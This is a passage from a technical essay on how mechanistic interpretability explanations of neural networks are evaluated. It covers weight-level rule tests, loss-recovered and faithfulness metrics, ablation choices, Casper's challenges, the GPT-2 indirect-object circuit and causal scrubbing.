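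The researchers compared four models. The first is a transformer from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), trained on Python code in a way that forces most of its weights to be exactly zero. Two more come from *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026). One is sparse and the other is an ordinary "dense" model, and both were trained on simple stories. The fourth is Pythia-70m, a small dense language model trained on varied text. The code model's training data isn't public, so the researchers used a similar collection of Python code.

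For each weight in a sample, they ran the model with the weight intact and with the weight set to zero, and found the places in the text where the predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and proposed 100 short Python rules for when the weight matters. Each rule looks at a token and up to eight tokens on either side, and returns true or false. The researchers then set the weight to zero everywhere except where the rule is true, and calculated how much of the damage this undoes:

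recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L) / (L_off − L)

Here L is the loss of the intact model, L_off is the loss with the weight set to zero everywhere, and L_rule is the loss with the weight restored only where the rule is true. The "inverse" is calculated the same way, but with the weight restored only where the rule is false. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule has a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25, and is true at no more than half of all positions. A rule that is true at a random 40% of positions would have a recovery of about 0.4 and an inverse of about 0.6, so it would fail both the recovery and inverse thresholds.

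One weight in the code model passes perfectly. Setting it to zero changes the loss by only 0.00042. Restoring the weight just at the words "import" and "from" undoes the whole change, and restoring it everywhere else undoes none of it.

On held-out text, 17–35% of nonzero weights in the sparse models were interpretable, compared with 5–9% in the dense ones. In the later version of the study, the range for the sparse models is 12–31%. That version also adds a stricter test, which scores each weight on ten separate samples of text and keeps only the weights that clearly beat a baseline. A sizeable share of the sparse models' weights still pass, but almost none of the dense models' do. The gap between the two kinds of model therefore holds up, but most of the apparent successes in dense models were due to chance.

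The percentages are less reliable. Changing the language model that proposes the rules moved them by up to about 30 percentage points, with stronger models finding more interpretable weights. They also depend on the form of the rules. For example, one weight helps the code model avoid closing a string too early. When rules could look only at the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. A rule that could look back eight tokens scored 0.83. So a weight that fails the test may have a clear role that the rules can't express.

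A weight that passes still has an incomplete entry, because the rule gives the inputs on which the weight matters but not what it contributes on those inputs. Neuronpedia describes Weightpedia, a public reference by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim for looking up individual weights of the code model.

### What to count

Saying that a record covers 80% of a network requires deciding what the network's parts are. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the obvious candidates, such as neurons, attention heads and layers, don't always correspond to anything interpretable.

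Weights are easy to count, but the share documented depends heavily on how zeros are treated. If a sparse network has a million weights, of which 10,000 are nonzero and 2,500 of those have good descriptions, the descriptions cover 25% of the nonzero weights, or 99.25% of all weights if a zero needs no explanation. The second figure mostly measures how sparse the network is. In the ICML study, nonzero weights with larger effects on the loss were more likely to be interpretable, so weighting the count by effect would probably raise the documented share.

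A third option is to measure behavioural coverage, which Barez and colleagues define as the fraction of prompts on which intervening on the chosen parts has an effect above some threshold. This is a weak test of documentation. Removing an entire early layer would disrupt the output on nearly every prompt, so that layer would have almost full coverage even if nobody had documented it. Barez and colleagues also list "unexplained variance", the share of the variation in a layer's activations that a reconstruction, such as a sparse autoencoder's, fails to reproduce. Unexplained variance can be close to zero even if every feature in the reconstruction has a wrong description or none.

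Parts with several roles make the counting harder still. The invented neuron responds to months, but 450 of its 2,400 activations are on weekdays. Documenting only the month role leaves out a quarter of its activity, and adding the weekday role raises the share covered to 94%. In the ICML study, a neuron in the sparse story model looks like a detector of speech verbs such as "said" and "whispered", but a one-line label would leave out most of what its input weights do. It has 86 nonzero input weights, and the researchers examined the 20 strongest. Six respond to speech verbs, three lower the neuron's activation on mental verbs such as "thought" and "believed", seven respond to punctuation, and four handle modal verbs and a few specific words or patterns. The remaining 66 weights had effects too small to measure reliably.

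Descriptions of all the parts can leave out how the parts combine. If one part of a medical model computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure, a reader needs to know whether the model adds the two or multiplies them. Merry and colleagues require both "structural coverage", meaning that every part has a verified explanation, and "compositional coverage", meaning that every combination has one too. They report both figures and call a model fully explained only when both are complete. They distinguish this from an "explainable" model, for which such an account exists whether or not anyone has written it. Their complete example is PREDICT, a statistical model of heart disease risk used in New Zealand clinics, which is far simpler than a language model.

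### Connections that do no useful work

Some connections in a trained network may have no purpose to document. Interference weights are connections that are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied them at Anthropic in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model in terms of "virtual weights", which each give the direct effect of one token, position or feature on another. These connections all pass through a channel only 256 numbers wide, so they overlap, and strengthening a useful one can create others by accident.

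The clearest example is how the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After the token "IN", the correct next token is "E", but the largest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever the connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Other connections usually outweigh it.

A connection's size doesn't reveal whether it is interference, although the largest connections from a feature for Chinese text are helpful and easy to understand. Turner, Wu and Batson therefore measure a connection's "effectiveness", which is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its "helpfulness", which is how much the loss rises when they remove it. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01.

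This still leaves a large record. The rewritten model has 331 million virtual weights, and nearly half of a random sample were helpful on average, though many only slightly. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take an estimated 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, which is more than the number of parameters in the original model. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that better filters alone won't be enough and that describing the model will take different features.

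An interference weight should be documented because it is part of the calculation, slightly raises the loss, and could matter more on text unlike the training data. A sensible entry would say that the connection has no useful role on the tested inputs and give its measured effect. Without that measurement, researchers could label anything they failed to understand "interference". The entry doesn't need to give the weight a purpose, and a researcher who invents one for the connection between "IN" and "utions" will be wrong. Such an entry still wouldn't document a parameter, because each virtual weight is a product of the model's matrices and can't be deleted by editing a single original weight.

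### Making the record auditable

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field needs a shared way to check its claims after publication. Its main example is two peer-reviewed papers on how small networks learn group operations, which are rules for combining elements such as rotations. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism. Wu and colleagues (2025) later found that both were partly right, but that differences in their experimental methods had made the results impossible to compare.

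The proposal has three parts. The first is a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments, criticisms and partial results at any time. Much of this material already exists, but it is scattered across forum threads, social media and private messages. The second is a set of guidelines developed from those discussions. Early examples include running a method on a random network, testing explanations on held-out and altered inputs, reporting unfavourable cases, and using interventions to test correlations. The third is software that traces each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If an assumption proves false, the software would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert the people who follow them.

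Lan and colleagues point to similar standards in other fields, such as the minimum information that biologists report for certain gene experiments. They answer the objection that formal standards would stifle a young field. They say the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that meeting them shouldn't count as proof that a study is correct. The platform doesn't yet have a community of users, and the proposal doesn't set a level of coverage at which a network would count as fully documented.

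Sharing code and data would have made the dispute over group operations easier to investigate, but rerunning each team's code might only have reproduced both conclusions. An audit also has to change the method and check whether the conclusion still holds. Likewise, a useful replication of a single neuron's entry would test the description on new passages as well as the original ones, because scores vary so much between draws.

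## Matching the network's outputs

The most common test of an explanation is to use it to predict the network's outputs. A prediction counts as right if the network gives the same output, even when that output is a mistake. Papers on circuits often call this kind of match "faithfulness" too. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses "behavioural faithfulness" for matching the outputs and "explanatory faithfulness" for matching the steps that lead to them.

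### Running an explanation as a predictor

Researchers can run an explanation written as code on the same inputs as the network and compare the outputs. An explanation of one part can't produce outputs by itself, so they put it in place of that part and run the rest of the network as usual. To test a circuit, they run the network with other parts ablated. In these last two tests, the network itself still computes part of the output. For example, when Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested the 2022 circuit for working out who receives something, in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, they kept all the layers between the attention layers running, although the circuit includes only attention heads.

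The agreement rate is the share of inputs on which the explanation and the network give the same top answer. It ignores how confident each of them is. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full sets of probabilities:

D = Σ p(k) × ln[p(k) / q(k)]

Here p(k) is the network's probability for answer k, q(k) is the explanation's, and the sum runs over all possible answers. D is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Researchers usually average D over many inputs.

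Agreement and divergence can conflict. Given 3 and 5, the hand-built network with ten weights puts 98% on the first position. An explanation that puts 60% there agrees with the network, but its divergence is 0.42. Given 3 and 3.1, the network puts 55% on the first position. An explanation that puts 45% there disagrees with the network, but its divergence is 0.02. The plain rule "choose the smaller" gives the other answer a probability of zero, which makes its divergence infinite, so divergence can't be used to score the rule unless somebody adds a level of confidence.

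A close copy of one layer's activations doesn't guarantee a close copy of the outputs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate a layer using a small number of active features. Transcoders reproduced the layers' outputs about as well as replacements built from the layers' own neurons, but the model as a whole diverged much further from the original. (The neuron-based versions had an advantage, since their training partly rewarded a low divergence.)

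How the match is measured also matters. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a small language model chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. Its divergence measure covers only the 100 highest-scoring tokens, so it would miss a disagreement about the rest.

### Loss recovered

Another common measure is the recovery score for single weights, rearranged and applied to any explanation:

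loss recovered = (ablated loss − explanation's loss) / (ablated loss − network's loss)

The ablated loss is the loss after researchers remove the part that the explanation covers, often by setting its activations to zero. Suppose this loss is 4.0, the loss with the explanation in place is 2.2, and the intact network's loss is 2.0. The explanation then recovers (4.0 − 2.2) / (4.0 − 2.0) = 90% of the loss.

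This score depends heavily on how much damage the ablation does. If removing the part raised the loss to 12 instead of 4, the same explanation would score 98%. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) lists one autoencoder that recovers 95.28% of the loss although it raises the loss from 2.54 to 3.18, which cuts the probability of the correct next token by nearly half on a typical token. The score is high only because setting the activations to zero raises the loss to 16.15. Researchers still use this baseline, for example in *Aligned Training* (2026).

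Even with a sensible baseline, an explanation that scores 90% can leave out most of what makes a strong model strong. If a much smaller model also has a loss of 2.2, an explanation could score 90% by covering only what the smaller model can do. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris argue this in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue with Neel Nanda. Measured from an ablated baseline, GPT-2 small already achieves most of GPT-4's reduction in loss, because so much of that reduction comes from basic knowledge such as syntax. Greenblatt roughly estimates that an explanation of GPT-4 would have to recover about 99%, since anything below 98% would bring its performance down to that of GPT-3.5.

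Nanda found this compelling but doubted that 99% was necessary or realistic. Ablations put a network into unusual states, so some of the lost performance may come from the test rather than from a fault in the explanation. Nanda also thought that the important differences between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 lie in a few places where only GPT-4 gets the answer right. If so, researchers should test explanations in those places, because they barely affect an average over ordinary text.

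One can also convert the loss into training compute, as the share of the original compute needed to train a model to the same loss. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) does this for an autoencoder that OpenAI inserted into GPT-4. The autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss measured from zero, but the resulting model was only as good as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Bushnaq and colleagues report similar figures for their decomposed language model, which has a loss of 2.71. With all the pieces active and the remainder left out, the loss is 2.72, which corresponds to 82% of the compute, so an increase of only 0.01 represents nearly a fifth of the model's training. When they keep only the pieces that matter most for each input, the loss rises to 3.02, or 8% of the compute.

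Loss recovered compares the explanation's average loss with the network's, rather than comparing their outputs on each input. An explanation that does worse than the network on some inputs and better on others can have the same average loss, and so score 100%, while disagreeing with the network on many inputs.

### What a sample can establish

Suppose a researcher compares an explanation with a network on 3,000 random inputs and finds no disagreement. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. For p = 0.1% the chance is about 5%, so the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of inputs, so a bound ten times tighter requires ten times as many inputs. The bound holds only if the inputs are drawn independently and the researcher did not use them to build the explanation.

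An explanation can match a network's outputs on all 3,000 test inputs and still be false. The trained ten-parameter network departs from the rule "choose the smaller" on about one in 13,000 pairs, so a test on 3,000 pairs has a 79% chance of finding no exception. For a language model, a disagreement rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 disagreements per million tokens. If a model behaves differently after a phrase that appears in one input in a million, a test on 3,000 inputs has a 0.3% chance of including that phrase.

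The bound also applies only to the distribution the inputs were drawn from. For example, testing on texts of up to 32 characters would never reveal the bug in Jane Street's MD5 network. That network outputs 0 for almost any text, so the explanation "it always outputs 0" would pass any random test that is practical to run.

Researchers can look for exceptions by choosing inputs that seem likely to break the explanation. Finding one disproves an exact claim, but a failed search doesn't give a numerical bound. To rule out exceptions, they have to either test every input, which is possible only for small input spaces, or prove a worst-case guarantee.

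### Reproducing the mistakes

If a network is right 99% of the time, a predictor that always gives the correct answer agrees with it 99% of the time and reproduces none of its mistakes. Such a predictor describes the task, and someone who had never examined the network could write it. A hand-built network that outperforms the trained one is also flawed as an explanation of it, because it doesn't make all the same mistakes.

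Zhang, Geng and colleagues therefore measure agreement separately on the inputs that the network gets right and those it gets wrong. To agree on an input the network gets wrong, the circuit has to give the same wrong answer. They tested GPT-2 small on the recipient task, where it chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences. When they replaced the ablated activations with average ones, four circuits agreed with the model on 97.3–99.5% of the sentences it got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of its mistakes. One circuit favoured the correct name by a wider average margin than the model did, and reproduced the fewest mistakes.

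The gap between the two agreement rates arises partly because many mistakes are near-ties, which a tiny inaccuracy in the explanation can tip either way. On some multiple-choice science questions, the gap shrank or vanished when the researchers compared mistakes with correct answers that the model had chosen by equally narrow margins. But a gap remained for every circuit on the sentences about recipients.

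Those mistakes had causes that the circuit had left out. The researchers added 63 components to the 2022 circuit, each an attention head at a particular position in the sentence. On fresh sentences, the share of mistakes the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit reproduced at most 41% of the mistakes. One cause that was missing from the original circuit was the object being given, which affects which person the model names. When the researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with information from a sentence about a snack, 107 of the 137 newly reproduced mistakes became correct answers.

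A claim of full interpretation covers a network's mistakes too, and people who want to know when the network will fail need those explained most. An explanation that doesn't reproduce every mistake can still be useful, just as a physicist can often leave out air resistance. Reproducing the mistakes doesn't prove that an explanation has the right mechanism. In some of the tests on recipients, adding a bias towards the wrong name reproduced as many mistakes as more elaborate corrections did.

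The choice of score can also lead researchers to keep the worse of two circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of equally large circuits, some of them edited for the comparison. In some pairs, the usual score favours the circuit that is worse at reproducing the intact model's answers, including its mistakes. This can happen because the parts of a circuit receive different inputs once the rest of the model is ablated. In 96 of 100 selected cases, restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed the ranking.

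### Casper's two challenges

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, posted two networks and asked people to use mechanistic interpretability to work out the hidden rule behind each one's training labels. Casper explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that researchers usually pick problems that suit their methods, and that these challenges didn't let them choose. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both.

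The first network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two classes, with 95.6% accuracy on the test set. Casper had labeled each picture by adding up the differences between its pixels and those of a particular image of a "1". Pictures with a small or large total got the label 1, and those in between got the label 0. Casper gave out the image as a hint.

*Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges EIS VII* describes how the pair found the rule. In a layer of 200 neurons, they identified 48 that respond to pictures resembling the "1", 31 that respond to pictures resembling its negative, and 121 that do nothing useful. If either active group responds strongly enough, the network outputs 1. Their formula multiplies each pixel of the picture by the matching pixel of the "1" minus a half, adds up the results, and assigns the label 0 to a middle range. It looks different from Casper's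 rule but is nearly equivalent. If c is a black or white pixel of the "1", with a value of 0 or 1, and x is the picture's pixel, then

|x − c| = c − 2x(c − ½)

so a middle range of one total corresponds to a middle range of the other.

Casper confirmed the solution and called it a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. The formula agreed with 96.2% of the network's labels, and the pair thought the network's own errors could plausibly account for the rest. Casper's rule itself would score about the same, since it agrees with the network exactly when the network is right. So the pair had found the intended rule and a convincing mechanism, but they probably hadn't explained the network's mistakes. Another person found the rule without identifying a mechanism, by using the hint and experimenting with the network's inputs and outputs, and Casper regretted having given the hint.

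The second network was a one-layer transformer that reads two whole numbers from 0 to 112, x and y, and outputs 0 or 1. Casper's rule for the labels was:

1. Take the whole part of x^1.5, find its remainder after division by 8, and subtract 5. Call the result z.
2. Add 3 to z if x² is less than 200√y.
3. Subtract 2 from z if y² is less than 600√x.
4. If z is now below −3 and x + y is less than 133, add 5.5.
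5. The label is 0 if z is negative and 1 otherwise.

For x = 40, this gives 0 for every y up to 64 and 1 for every larger y. Casper trained the network on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it labelled 98.6% of all pairs correctly.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found nothing resembling these steps in the network. They first fixed the attention heads at their average behaviour, which left 92.9% of the outputs unchanged. In this simplified network, x and y each add a learned number to each of two totals, and the output is 1 only if both totals pass a threshold. The learned numbers follow no obvious formula. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had mostly memorised the pattern of labels in compressed form and filled in the gaps. They also concluded that nobody could recover Casper's rule from the network because it had never learned the rule.

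They therefore submitted a mechanism without the rule Casper had asked for, and Casper marked the challenge "solved*". Casper added the asterisk because they had argued that the requested program was impractical to find instead of finding it. Casper could have rejected the solution but thought it thorough and illuminating enough to win. The solution also supported Casper's suspicion that networks often interpolate between examples instead of learning neat programs.

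### Objections to the second solution

Casper himself criticized the solution for not explaining the network's mistakes. They occur only near the curved boundaries that steps 2 and 3 create, while the network handles the stripes from the remainder in step 1 very well.

Rick Goldstein, who studied the same network, disputed the conclusion that it has no coherent algorithm. Goldstein argued that the network learns a pattern for each value of x, such as "0, then 1", and roughly where in y the label should change. It may find those points by interpolation, but comparing y with a cut-off is still an algorithm. Goldstein also found that attention matters more than the first solution suggested. Fixing every head except one left 97.1% of the outputs unchanged, so most of the loss from fixing all of them came from that one head.

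In *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*, Goldstein (2023) tested an early version of this idea by setting a transformer's weights by hand. The hand-built network followed Casper's rule perfectly, which proved that the method could work, but it made none of the trained network's mistakes. Adding random noise to its representation of y produced errors near the boundaries, but only some resembled the trained network's. Goldstein also trained a simple classifier to predict each network's output from its activations after the attention layer. The classifier was right 85.2% of the time for the trained network and 75.5% for the hand-built one. A revised version reached 84.0%, but Goldstein ended up slightly less confident in the hypothesis.

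### Which target counts

Casper asked for the rule that produced the labels. That suits a contest, because the organiser knows the answer, but it is the wrong target for interpreting a network. Training rewards a network for matching the labels, whether or not it uses that rule.

Agreement with the network's outputs doesn't identify the right explanation here either. Casper's rule agrees with the network on 98.6% of pairs. The two totals that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn extracted from the simplified network agree with the full network on only 91.5%, about 900 fewer pairs. So the rule they argued was absent from the network matches its outputs better than the mechanism they found in it. The totals get more than 1,000 outputs wrong, which counts against the claim that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had explained the whole network but doesn't show that Casper's rule describes the network's method.

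In Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a series of small trained networks that continued into 2026, solvers must identify the algorithm the network has learned. This is a better target but harder to judge, because knowing the training task doesn't tell the organisers which algorithm the network uses.

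## Testing the internal steps by intervention

Two programs can give the same output on every input and still work in different ways. Suppose a network outputs 1 only if three bits, x, y and z, are all 1. It might first compute m, which is 1 if x and y are both 1, and then combine m with z. Or it might add up the three bits in one step and check whether the total is 3. Comparing inputs with outputs can't show which method the network uses, but changing something inside it can. Suppose x is 0, y and z are 1, and we force m to 1. A two-step network then outputs 1 instead of 0, whereas a one-step network has no m to change.

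*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this kind of error in a toy network that computes logical formulas by a known method. The explanations came from transcoders whose features can contribute directly to several later layers. These explanations matched the network's behaviour but replaced its chains of steps with sums of single steps.

To test a mechanism, researchers therefore change activations and check whether the output responds as the explanation predicts. (Causal abstraction is a formal version of this idea.)

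### What to put in place of an activation

The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces the activation of one part of the network. The result depends on the replacement value. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation uses the part's average activation over some set of inputs. Resampling ablation uses the part's activation on another, randomly chosen input.

The choice matters even in the hand-built network with ten weights, which compares P′ = ReLU(b − a) with Q′ = ReLU(a − b). If a and b come from a standard normal distribution, Q′ averages about 0.56. Ablating Q′ in the three ways gives these results:

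| Replacement for Q′ | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Its average, 0.56 | 84.5% | 15.5% | 0% |
| Its value on a random other pair | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |

Mean ablation makes Q′ look least important, but it also changes the network's method. The ablated network outputs the first position if P′ is above a fixed threshold of 0.56 and the second otherwise, whereas the intact network has no such threshold.

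Zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of a network may rely on an activation's usual average as a constant. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists two further options: adding random noise to the network's input, and "optimal ablation", which replaces the activation with whichever constant gives the lowest loss. Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) and found that it produced smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier kinds of ablation did.

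*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for resampling, which replaces an activation with its value on a random input. When researchers claim that a part of a network is unimportant, they usually mean that its activation carries no information relevant to the task. Resampling tests this claim because it keeps the activation typical and removes only its connection to the current input. Replacing the activation with an enormous number would test the stronger claim that the network never uses the part at all, but it would break almost any network.

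Resampling can also miss parts of a network that matter when researchers copy activations between matched pairs of prompts. If both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, swapping activations never disturbs the parts that carry the name, so the test can't detect that those parts matter. Leo Gao's team at OpenAI preferred mean ablation for this reason.

Even "mean ablation" is ambiguous unless researchers say which inputs they averaged over. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways ablation experiments often differ and shows, using three published circuits, that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to these differences. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits for a task about code documentation by replacing activations with those from altered prompts. When its researchers used average activations instead, two of the circuits scored 0.00,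 while a third, in another model, still scored 0.92.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The best-known set of tests for a circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied the circuit for indirect object identification, the task of working out who receives something. The model gets an unfinished sentence about two people, such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", and should predict "Mary" as the next word.

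Let F(C) be the score for the correct name minus the score for the wrong one, averaged over many sentences, when the researchers ablate everything outside circuit C. Let M be the whole model, and let C∖K mean C with the parts in K ablated as well. The tests are:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of parts in C.
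- **Minimality:** for every part v in C, there should be a set K of other parts in C for which |F(C∖(K and v)) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Wang and colleagues illustrate these with a model that has two identical routes to the answer, A and B. Suppose that F is 4 if at least one route works and 0 if neither does, and that the model also has a part D that does nothing.

| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Best minimality score of its least useful part |
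|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A, B and D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful. The first is incomplete, because removing A leaves the circuit empty while the model can still use B. The third isn't minimal, because removing D never changes anything. In the second, removing A has an effect only after B is removed, so the minimality test must allow other parts to be removed first.

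The example also shows that different circuits can be equally faithful, since A alone and B alone pass equally well. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) measures the overlap between two such circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. The overlap between A and B is zero.

Researchers still use the names faithfulness, completeness and minimality, but often for other quantities. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), faithfulness is the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions, and minimality is the fraction of the model's connections in the circuit. The paper tests completeness, which it also calls necessity, by ablating the whole circuit and checking that the rest of the model fails. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) rescales the scores so that a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of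 1 and a completeness of 0. Ablating the whole circuit takes little compute, but it checks only one of the sets K that the 2022 definition covers.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

The circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. If each head is counted separately at each position in the sentence, the circuit contains 1.1% of the total. The proposed method has three steps: some heads detect that a name has appeared twice, others reduce the attention that later heads give to the repeated name, and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

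Wang and colleagues tested what some of these heads represent as well as whether they matter. The heads that suppress the repeated name could be passing on which name it is, or where in the sentence it first appeared. The researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, so that each kind of information was either correct or reversed. (They also tried a random name.) The final score was close to

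2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each term is 1 if the information is correct and −1 if it is reversed. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured score was −3.16, so the model preferred the wrong name. Position therefore matters more than the name itself. An ordinary ablation would have shown only that these heads are important.

For the three tests, the researchers used mean ablation, with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names. Averages from the original sentences would have given the circuit extra information, because each of those sentences repeats a name. The intact model's score, F, was 3.56 and the circuit's differed by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's score. In the minimality test, every head had an effect of at least 1% of the original score, though some were only slightly above that.

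Completeness was the hardest test. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could only test a sample. The gaps were small for random subsets and for whole groups of heads. But when the researchers built up subsets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's score. These subsets usually mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious meaning. A simpler circuit, without two of the groups, was about as faithful as the full one. It was less complete when tested on random subsets, but the targeted search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

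The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, which process each position separately. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all of these layers together made the model unable to do the task. So the model needs computation that the explanation doesn't describe. Wang and colleagues also didn't know why the suppressing heads attend to the positions they do.

Still, a prediction based on the explanation held for the full model. If the model works by finding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Adding a sentence that repeated Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", raised the rate at which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples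 without the circuit.

### Parts that take over

The three name movers are the heads that contribute most to the correct answer. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the model's score fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers added eight of these "backup name movers" to the circuit. Four of the eight behave much like the originals, while the others have more varied roles. The ablation also made one head that normally pushes against the correct answer push less hard, and made another begin to help.

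Researchers now call this self-repair, and it makes ablation results hard to interpret. A 5% drop would suggest that the name movers barely matter, though the intact model relies mostly on them. Conversely, the backups seem important after an ablation but contribute little on ordinary inputs. The completeness test requires a circuit to include the backups, so a complete circuit describes what the model would do if damaged as well as what it normally does.

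Wang and colleagues guessed, but had not tested, that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. One remedy is to ablate parts together, which can reveal the backups. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) does this on the same task, though only for small circuits far below full faithfulness.

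That study also shows why a circuit's size means little unless its faithfulness is known. It compared an ordinarily trained model with one trained on adversarial examples. The two models needed circuits of about the same size at 85% faithfulness, but the ordinary model needed a much larger circuit closer to full faithfulness.

### Causal scrubbing step by step

A circuit is a list of parts, and the tests above don't check claims about what those parts compute. Causal scrubbing tests such claims by identifying which activations should be interchangeable if the explanation is correct, swapping all of them at once, and measuring how much the network's performance drops.

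Redwood's example is a network that reads three numbers and has internal parts A, B, C and D. The test goes as follows.

1. **State the hypothesis.** A represents whether the first number is above 3, B represents whether the second is, and D represents whether at least one of them is. The third number and part C don't matter.
2. **Pick an input.** Take 5, 6, 7. According to the hypothesis, D stands for "yes".
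3. **Swap D.** Choose a random input on which D should also be "yes", such as 8, 0, 4. If the hypothesis is right, the network should work equally well with D's activation from this input.
4. **Swap the parts that feed D.** For 8, 0, 4, A should be "yes" and B "no". So take A from any input whose first number is above 3, such as 4, 1, 9, and B from any input whose second number isn't, such as 2, 3, 8. Take C from any input at all.
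5. **Swap the unimportant inputs.** A should depend only on the first number, so give it the 4 along with a second and third number from yet another input. Do the same for B.
6. **Measure the loss.** Compute D and the output from this patchwork, compare the output with the correct answer for 5, 6, 7, and repeat for many inputs.

If A checks whether the first number is above 5, swapping in the 4 will turn its "yes" into a "no", D will often be wrong, and the loss will rise. Simply ablating A would have shown only that A matters, which is true on either account.

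Redwood tried this on a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The score is 100% if scrubbing leaves the loss unchanged and 0% if the loss is as bad as with shuffled labels. The broadest claims were that two attention heads check that the string starts with an open bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, and that a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. Adding detail about how the first two heads do this gave a score of 88%, adding detail about the third instead gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%. In the test with both, a single run combined activations from up to 51 inputs.

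A second experiment tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, in a two-layer language model. The simple version of the account recovered 35% of the performance. This rose to 86% after the researchers let the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and let information flow along several more paths.

A score is hard to interpret unless we know how specific the hypothesis is. A vague hypothesis permits few swaps, so it is barely tested. The claim that everything in the network matters permits none and scores 100%, much as the network itself is a trivially correct interpretation of its own behaviour. One of the method's authors later wrote that their biggest regret about the research was having thought they knew what the scores meant, when they couldn't say whether low scores meant the explanations were basically wrong or mostly right with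 small gaps.

The method can also pass false or incomplete explanations. It swaps activations only when the hypothesis gives them exactly the same value. In the ten-parameter network, P′ represents the continuous quantity b − a, which is almost never the same for two random inputs. The method can then replace the activation of P′ only with itself, which doesn't test the claim about P′. The method also can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data.

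Some omissions improve a hypothesis's score. GPT-2 small has heads that make the correct name less likely, which may reduce the penalty for confident mistakes. On sentences where the name movers are right, these heads only make the output worse. A hypothesis that ignores them scrambles their activations, which removes the harm and makes the name movers seem to explain more than they do. Redwood suggested letting an adversary add whichever detail to the hypothesis changes the result most. Scrubbing can also require too much computation, because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

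### Training networks to have small circuits

Wang and colleagues studied a model that was already trained, so they had to work with whatever structure it had. Three years later, in November 2025, OpenAI released *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which instead describes training models whose circuits should be easy to separate.

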